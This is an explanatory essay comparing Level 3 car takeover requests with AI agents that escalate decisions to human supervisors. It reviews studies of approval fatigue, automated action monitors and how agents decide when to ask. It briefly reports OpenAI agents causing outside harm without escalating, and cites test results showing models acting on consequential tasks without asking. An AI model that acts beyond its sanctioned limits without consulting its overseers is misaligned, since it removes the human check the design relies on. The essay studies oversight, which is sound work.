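# What Level 3 driving handovers teach about AI agents that escalate decisions to human supervisors

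## What is the Level 3 dilemma, and how does it map onto AI agents?

In conditional driving automation, or Level 3, the car does all the driving within set conditions and the person behind the wheel may look away. But when the car meets something it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must resume driving within seconds. Automation researchers have long doubted that people can do this well, because someone who has spent half an hour reading email does not know what is on the road.

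The same doubt now applies to some AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as writing code or searching the web. An agent can work alone for long stretches and escalate the hard cases, which means it stops or flags them so that a human supervisor can decide. By the time an escalation arrives, the supervisor may be doing something else.

### Who watches the road

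SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards for vehicles, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation on any road a human driver could manage, and the dilemma arises in the middle of that range.

At Level 2 (partial driving automation), the car steers and controls its own speed, and the driver watches the road throughout. Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system is not required to warn anyone of a problem. The driver has to notice it without being alerted and step in.

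At Level 3 the car also monitors the road. SAE International (2021) calls the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise the car or watch the road while the system is running but must be prepared to drive when a request comes. The only thing the driver must react to without a request is an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part.

At Level 4, the car also deals with its own emergencies. When a component fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it brings itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, whether or not anybody responds. For example, it might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. The people inside are passengers and may sleep.

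All of this describes roles that the manufacturer assigns. In SAE International's own example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, so a level number indicates who should be watching the road but not whether that person is doing so. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. They found that its wording differs from how those groups understand it, though they concede that a clearly better scale is hard to propose.

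Instead of watching, a Level 3 driver must have what SAE International calls receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention reliably to a signal. An earlier edition of the standard, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), gives the example that a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either one. That is true, and the case for Level 3 relies heavily on it. But someone who picks up a telephone has a few moments to find out who is calling and why, while a driver who answers a takeover request has to take over a situation already under way, possibly at motorway speed.

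### The dilemma

The argument against Level 3 has two premises.

1. Delegation invites disengagement. A person who hands a task to a machine that does it well, and who has leave to look away, will look away and lose track of what the machine is doing.
2. Rare, rapid rescue requires engagement. A person who must occasionally prevent harm within seconds needs to know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next (researchers call this situation awareness), and needs the skill to act on it.

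People buy a Level 3 car so they can disengage from driving, but they can take over when needed only if they have not disengaged too much. Better engineering does not obviously help, since a car that needs help less often gives its driver more reason to disengage and less practice at taking over. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post on self-driving cars, illustrates this with a hypothetical car that needs its owner to drive once every 15,000 miles, which is less than once a year, or perhaps 50 times in a lifetime. At a typical handover, the owner would have driven about 25 times before, most recently over a year ago, and would face a situation too complex for the software.

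The premises conflict only if every qualifier in the second one holds. Drivers who got a request every few minutes would stay alert and practiced. Drivers who had ten minutes to respond could put down their phones and study the road before taking over. A car that could always stop itself safely would be a Level 4 car and wouldn't need the driver to take over.

Google saw early evidence for the first premise when it lent self-driving prototypes to employees for their commutes and filmed them. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* reproduces a passage by the journalist John Markoff in which two former Google engineers say the cameras recorded people climbing into the back seat and out of an open window while the car drove. Google then switched to a design with no steering wheel or pedals. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, Google's self-driving business, later told reporters that it was hard for such people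 to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". The film is good evidence that people disengage, even when the design relies on their oversight. But it gives no rate of failed takeovers, so the episode offers little support for the second premise beyond Krafcik's statement.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument predates self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge made it about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She found two ironies in the attitude of designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to automate their jobs away. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes taking over when things go wrong.

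Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary running does. Operators' knowledge of the plant also decays, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

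A separate problem is that the operator may not know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must act at once doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it decides faster and on more information than a person. The operator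 can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from plant practice, and reported no experiment of her own. Her point about losing skill applies less well to cars than her point about losing track of the current situation. Her argument about skill assumes an operator who hardly ever works by hand, but a typical Level 3 feature in SAE International's examples drives only in motorway traffic jams, and the owner drives the rest of the trip. A driver can lose track of the situation within a single trip, however much they usually drive by hand, so this is the stronger half of the case against Level 3 as it stands.

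She also recommended that the plant shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. A person has time to work out what is happening if the process can run on for several minutes. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### The defence of Level 3

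Level 3 has a reasonable defence along those lines, and most of it is in the standard. The system drives only in restricted conditions, such as slow stop-and-go motorway traffic, and must itself enforce those limits by not operating outside them. Manufacturers can add driver monitoring, such as an eye-tracking camera, to detect drivers who have done more than look away, for example by falling asleep. After a takeover request, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. If the driver still does not respond, SAE International describes a function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. On this view, the second premise is too strong, because the driver only needs to be awake and reachable, and the design gives them time to get ready to take over.

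Driver monitoring is the weakest part of that reply. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, a column from 2024, describes a test-track study in which Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, gave drivers distraction alerts. The alerts kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30 per cent of them still let the car run into an object. They told him afterwards that they had seen it and had trusted the car to deal with it. The result shows that a camera pointed at someone's eyes cannot measure whether that person is ready to act. It does not show that a Level 3 driver would ignore a request to take over, because these drivers had to step in unasked, as at Level 2.

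The warning period has also drawn criticism. Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge* gives the driver's allowance as ten seconds and contrasts it with sudden takeovers listed by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University. In one, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. In another, low sun or faded lane lines leave the cameras unable to locate the car. The lane-change case applies less directly to Level 3, because a Level 3 system has to perform the whole driving task, including emergency braking, and must itself avoid an obstacle that appears without warning. The article attributes several Tesla crashes to this situation, but Tesla's driver assistance was a Level 2 system, whose drivers were supposed to be watching.

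The remaining objection is that the car may not detect its own failure. The warning period and the automatic stop both begin with a takeover request. If the car misreads the road and issues no request, neither starts, and the driver may be reading, as Level 3 permits.

### One escalation by a coding agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. The environment might be a web browser, a file system or a company's database. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. By this definition, a highly capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before every step.

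In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to remove an outdated address field from a shop's software. Before the run, she lists the actions that need her approval, including changes to the live customer database. The agent searches the code, edits eleven files, runs the tests and fixes two that fail. She sees none of this because she is in a meeting.

The next command would delete a column from the live database. That matches a trigger on her list, so the agent stops before running it. (Feng and colleagues give two other triggers for this kind of agent: a failure that blocks the work, and the need for a password or key that only the user has.) The agent sends her the proposed command, the reason for it and the test results, then waits. Forty minutes later the developer reads the message without any of the context she would have had if she had done the work herself.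 She remembers that the accounts department runs a monthly report from the old column, looks it up, and refuses the deletion until the report has changed. The agent takes her answer as a new instruction, leaves the column alone, finishes the remaining edits and records the deletion as a task for later.

The forty-minute wait did no harm because the agent stopped before touching anything that customers use. If it had stopped halfway through the database change, with the old column gone and the new code not yet running, the shop might have been turning away orders while the developer sat in her meeting. Her role also differed from a driver's, because she made a decision and handed the work back, whereas a driver who answers a takeover request has to drive.

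### Three ways to supervise an agent

People supervise agents in at least three ways, and only one of them closely resembles Level 3.

A supervisor can approve each action, with the agent proposing a step and waiting for the person to agree to it. No driving level requires a driver to approve each turn of the wheel. Approving every step keeps the supervisor in constant contact with the work but risks approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as the prompts pile up.

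A supervisor can choose to answer only when asked, as the developer did. This is the Level 3 arrangement, in which the agent does the work and is responsible for detecting the cases that need a human, while the person may attend to other things.

A supervisor can instead monitor an agent that runs without asking, and stop it if something looks wrong. This is Level 2, where the human must notice problems. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post that applies Bainbridge's paper to office work, discusses this arrangement. Bainbridge's remarks on vigilance apply to it directly, but only indirectly to Level 3, where nobody has to keep watch.

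The last two differ in who has to notice the problem. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* makes the same distinction for vehicles, between handoffs that the computer starts and handoffs that the human starts. Real products can mix the two, and Level 3 does so by requiring the driver to react to a broken suspension. The driver feels that failure as the car pulls to one side, but a supervisor with an agent running in another window has no such physical cue.

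Feng and colleagues sort agents more finely, into five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets a blocker, needs a credential or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

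Of the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, the approver, at level 4, is closest to the Level 3 driver. Their open questions about that level include how to keep disengaged users from rubber-stamping requests and how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, which together amount to the Level 3 dilemma. They consider level 4 agents ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, where mistakes carry no significant risk, a much more cautious use than putting an agent in charge of a live database.

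Level 3 means different things for AI agents and cars. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the person at level 3 is a consultant whom the agent contacts regularly for advice. In Morris and colleagues' scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, level 3 is "AI as a collaborator", an equal partnership. Neither describes someone who, like the driver of a Level 3 car, may look away until called. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of companies' in-house agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels in the same section that presents SAE's driving levels as a model, so a reader could easily confuse the two sets of numbers. It is safer to use role names for agent levels and keep numbers for driving levels.

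Even the approver differs from a driver in ways that could determine whether the dilemma applies. Bainbridge thought the right remedy for a plant depended on factors such as how fast the process changes, how often the automation fails, and how simple and cheap the plant is to shut down. The table lists similar questions about agents.

| Point of comparison | The Level 3 car | The question for an agent |
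|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | The driver has seconds to respond | How long can an escalation wait before the answer comes too late? |
| Ability to pause | A moving car has to perform a manoeuvre in traffic in order to stop | Does halting leave everything as it was, or leave a job half done? |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a collision | Which actions can someone fully undo, and at what cost? |
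| Number supervised | A driver in the seat answers for one car | How many agents share one supervisor, and what if several escalate at once? |
| Self-detection of failure | The car must recognise its limits and faults in time to issue a request | Does the agent stop in the cases that need a person? |

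## Do people who supervise AI agents stop paying attention?

Google's film of its commuters supported the first premise of the Level 3 dilemma, that people tend to disengage when they delegate, but it didn't show how often this happens. Some rates are now available for people supervising AI agents, mostly from coding agents that ask a person to approve individual actions.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

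Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic then began switching users to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks the risky ones. The company's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment comparing this automated check with human reviewers.

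Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't their own. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

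The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, testers caught only 6, so having a typical tester review what the automated check missed would have stopped very few more.

Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command and the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who click quickly would reach 50 prompts more often, and they may have been careless from the start.

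Testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands before repetition had much chance to tire them, so fatigue within a session cannot be the main reason they missed so many.

The test environment probably affected the result. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is also impossible to tell whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer could pick out the careful reviewers only in the first case. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have been suspicious of everything.

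Anthropic also commissioned the experiment and published it in support of its own product. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, which the average tester evidently did not do.

13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers guarding live systems would catch a dangerous command. But people did so much worse than the automated check that, even allowing for unmotivated testers, approval prompts don't look like a dependable safeguard.

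### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's usage data seem to support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show that. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous. A supervisor who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99% of them, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, presumably because they also refuse some harmless commands they don't want. To tell whether supervisors are paying attention, someone has to know which requests were bad, as was the case with the planted command.

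Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval before it starts work, a much higher rate than for commands. This is decent evidence that they haven't stopped reading altogether, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan contains many choices a user might want to change, while a command to run the tests offers little to object to, so users would reject more plans even if they read both equally carefully.

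The settings people choose are better evidence, because people turn prompts off deliberately. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

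These users have stopped approving actions one at a time. They may still be supervising in some other way, or they may be running the agent on a disposable copy of their files, where there is little to supervise.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Six months before the switch to auto mode, Anthropic had studied how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

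Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less, intervening when something goes wrong instead of vetting each step. Their reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which usually requires having looked at the work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is easier to notice. These percentages are rough because Claude, the AI model inside Claude Code, classified the reasons.

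But interruptions could rise even while attention fell. A user who is asked to approve every action can object by refusing, but once the prompts are gone, the main way to object is to interrupt. A fair test would compare total refusals and interruptions with the number of actions that deserved an objection, but Anthropic doesn't report this. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic mentions two more possibilities in a footnote. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving actions one by one.

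A low number of interventions doesn't show that supervisors have stopped paying attention, either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. But the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, and many turns that short give nobody a reason to intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct.

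Usage data from other companies have a similar problem. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* found low human involvement in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. But the analysis ends a turn when the person next does something, so a very long turn is almost by definition one in which nobody intervened. The figures therefore don't necessarily show that people leave long jobs unattended.

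Studies that ask developers what they do describe oversight that a count of approvals or interruptions can miss. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched more or less closely depending on the task and situation. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. One felt that following it too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

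Both readings are probably right about different things. Experienced users seem to shift their attention from single commands to plans and results, and they object when those look wrong. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the job, but it offers little protection against one dangerous command in an otherwise reasonable plan, the case Anthropic planted.

### Supervisors who look and still miss

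Checking results has its own weakness, which *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied tests caught in two, and had a silent defect, an error that the tests missed, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

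Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory tests, such as running the code again or asking the agent to check it, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal that, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

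The participants who missed defects also didn't know they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases with a valid rating. The people who found defects spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing. A manager who judged attention by visible activity could easily mistake a less attentive supervisor for a more attentive one.

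The 39% success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also small, and some participants said the low stakes led them to check less. Their mistake of treating passing tests as proof of correct code generalises better than the success rate. Dhanorkar found developers doing the same in practice.

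People who supervise agents on ordinary websites face a similar problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer for a user. The agent's display listed each step it took, with summaries in between, but participants still missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested oversight on websites designed to manipulate visitors. They built 16 sites, each with a different trick, such as a box already ticked to share the visitor's data or a false claim that a product was running out. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw the other eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause a recording or skip the rest to signal disagreement. Letting it play counted as approval.

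Oversight helped overall. Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising, but their table of results shows improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Each figure is based on about 11 people, so the smaller differences mean little. Much of the benefit came from participants' caution. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, and so avoided tricks they had never identified.

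When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. When people supervised, those 5 tasks had the lowest avoidance rates, and the trick was avoided more than 90% of the time in the other 11.

| Trick in the tasks where Operator stopped to ask | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
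|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

So the agent was most cautious when its supervisors most needed to think, but they still fell for many of the tricks. Tang and colleagues report that when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, participants almost always examined the action and then confirmed it. Some regarded compulsory registration as normal. The method may exaggerate the failures, because a participant could approve by doing nothing, whereas a live agent would wait for an answer. Even so, asking for confirmation ensured only that someone looked at the decision.

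Supervising the agent also made people notice less. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing Operator, compared with 59% when working alone. Four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

### Habituation, rarity and automation bias

Researchers usually explain these lapses by three mechanisms, which predict different things about how to prevent them.

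Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps arriving with no consequence. A user who has clicked "approve" forty times without incident gives the next prompt less thought. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures is consistent with habituation, though the doubt about who reached the later prompts still applies. In preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment hints at how quickly vigilance can fade. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

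The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It comes from research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated luggage missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and more readily conclude that nothing is there. The effect depends on how often the danger occurs, whereas habituation depends on how many prompts a person has already seen. It could therefore help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly early on, if they already expected prompts to be harmless.

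People refused far more often in an experiment with far more bad actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who decided whether to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

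That comparison is loose because the people, the actions and the stakes all differed. Yan's data contain a better test, and it does not favour the prevalence effect. An AI model approved eight of the harmless actions without asking a second group of 44 people, so seven of the ten prompts they still saw were for actions nobody had requested. If rarity were the main problem, this group should have blocked a larger share of these unrequested actions than the first group did, but it blocked a slightly smaller share (53.9%).

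Preference may explain much of this. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They seem to have paid enough attention to judge whether they liked each action. Even people who study the same action can disagree about how dangerous it is. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement on which were risky was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An approval that a researcher counts as a miss may be an ordinary difference of opinion, although that is hard to argue for Anthropic's clearly dangerous command.

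Yan also let a third group write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Most chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited part of the third group separately and its strictest members had banned some actions outright. Still, it suggests that people may ask to be consulted without intending to refuse.

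The third mechanism is automation bias, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The supervisor may be alert and looking at the right thing but still give the machine's choice more weight than the evidence deserves. The participants who looked only at the product Operator had picked fit this description. So do some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, who asked the agent to check its own work and accepted the answer.

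Automation bias is also the mechanism best supported by the driving evidence. Drivers in the Volvo test-track study saw the object and trusted the car to deal with it, which habituation and rarity cannot fully explain. Google's commuters may have grown too comfortable after repeated uneventful trips, but film of them leaving the driver's seat does not show whether the cause was habituation or misplaced trust.

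The other two mechanisms transfer less well between driving and AI agents, because approval prompts are much more frequent than takeover requests and much less likely to matter. A coding agent may send its user dozens of prompts a day, almost all of them for harmless actions. A Level 3 driver should receive few takeover requests, and each one calls for action, so the driver has little chance to learn to ignore them. A Level 2 driver, who has to watch for rare failures without any request, is much more exposed to the prevalence effect.

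An agent that escalated only hard cases would share some of the Level 3 car's advantage. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants readily recognised faulty code when a failed test alerted them to it. The advantage would shrink if the agent also escalated many cases that needed no decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a model to argue this. In the model, every routine escalation uses up attention that a dangerous one will need, so an agent that asks five hundred times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. The result comes from a model, not a test on supervisors, but the human evidence on approval prompts gives reason to take it seriously.

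## Does an agent know when to ask for help?

An agent has to recognise which cases are hard before it can escalate only those. Level 3 driving likewise works only if the car recognises its own limits in time.

A missed escalation occurs when an agent handles a case that needed a human decision without asking for one. The supervisor is then like a Level 2 driver who doesn't know to watch the road. In July 2026, OpenAI agents caused harm outside the company without asking for help, and OpenAI didn't trace the harm to them until days later.

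### How two failure rates combine

An escalation prevents harm only if the agent asks and the human then decides correctly. For a supervisor who does nothing until asked, this means:

share of dangerous cases stopped = share the agent escalates × share of those the human catches

Suppose an agent meets 100 dangerous cases and escalates 80 of them. The table shows the outcome at several human catch rates, starting with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved.

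| Human catch rate | Stopped | Escalated but approved | Never escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 11 | 69 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Even a perfect supervisor can stop only the 80 cases out of 100 that the agent escalates. If the agent got better at asking, the number of cases stopped would rise much more with some supervisors than with others. If it escalated all 100, a supervisor who catches 13.6% would stop 14 instead of 11, while one who catches 90% would stop 90 instead of 72.

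The two rates can also affect each other. An agent could escalate more of the dangerous cases by asking about nearly everything, but so many requests would probably overload the human and lower their catch rate. Questions might also make people less alert to problems the agent did not ask about. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read answers from a language model, some of which contained an error. They pointed out the error in 38% of the faulty answers when the model had asked them nothing beforehand, and in 30% when it had asked clarifying questions. With 180 faulty answers in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that asking is harmless.

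### Rules about types of action

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as "ask before changing the live database". If the software around the agent enforces the rule, the rule works even when the model detects no problem. A Level 3 car relies heavily on rules like this to stay within its set conditions, most of which its sensors can check.

Language models don't seem to show this kind of caution on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which has a single added problem, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. The models were no more careful where a mistake would do lasting damage. They handled the problem tasks correctly 58.5% of the time when the job involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file,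 and 61.8% of the time when it only involved a report.

Telling the agent to ask is weaker than enforcing the rule in software. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review an action first, and in 16% of those where the user told them to go ahead. Some of the other 22% of runs may have failed before the agent reached the point of asking, but a user who had asked for a review still could not count on getting one.

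Fixed rules also miss dangers that depend on context. Liu and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. Writing a briefing is normally harmless, so no sensible list of risky actions would include it. Broad rules can also stop the agent when there is no danger. For example, a rule that covers every deletion will stop it even when it is deleting temporary files.

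### Asking when unsure

A more flexible agent would ask when it is unsure. The model might state how confident it is, or its confidence might be measured, for instance from the probabilities it assigns to different answers. In the simplest version, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake times the harm it would do exceeds the harm from asking. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1%.

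Research on learning to defer, which predates language agents, also accounts for human error. An early example is *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018). Suppose a program classifies X-rays and can either give a diagnosis or pass the image to a doctor. Its training data include the correct diagnoses and the doctor's past answers. Training penalises the program for its own mistakes when it gives a diagnosis and for the doctor's mistakes when it defers. It therefore learns to pass on the images that the doctor is more likely than the program to diagnose correctly. These may not be the images the program is most likely to get wrong, because the doctor may also misread a badly blurred image.

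This works only if the human keeps performing as they did in the training data. If a doctor starts approving by reflex, the learned division of work becomes wrong, and the program cannot detect the change.

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues applied a different method, conformal prediction, to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

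1. The language model proposes several next steps, such as picking up the plastic bowl or picking up the metal one. The system turns them into a multiple-choice question and adds an option for "none of these".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers run the same procedure on practice scenarios where a person has marked the right option, and record the probability the model gave to that option.
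4. They set a cutoff that the right option usually clears. With 99 practice scenarios and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of the recorded probabilities.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option at or above the cutoff. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the cutoff is 0.25 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above it, so the robot asks for help. With only a plastic bowl on the counter, the model might give it 0.95, and the robot would go ahead.

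The method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the right one in at least 90% of new scenarios, as long as these come from the same population as the practice ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the model gives the right option a low probability more often, the cutoff drops, so the method keeps more options and the robot asks for help more often.

But the guarantee is only an average, so all the dangerous cases could fall in the other 10%. It also holds only if new work resembles the practice scenarios, which is harder to arrange for an agent that might edit a website in the morning and a payroll system in the afternoon. Finally, the guarantee is only that the right answer is among the options, and a person still has to pick it.

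*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested how well language models judge when to escalate. Models differed widely in how likely a mistake had to be before they asked for help, and a model's size didn't predict this threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models in the same family, had thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Models made close to the best possible choices when they were given time to reason and told what mistakes and reviews cost. But the experiment used fixed, known costs, and a developer rarely knows what a wrong change to a database would cost.

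*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. A weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of eventual success and hands the task over to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. In simulations, the method failed when those estimates were badly calibrated, for example when the model estimated a 90% chance of success on tasks it mostly failed.

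### Repeated failure and second opinions

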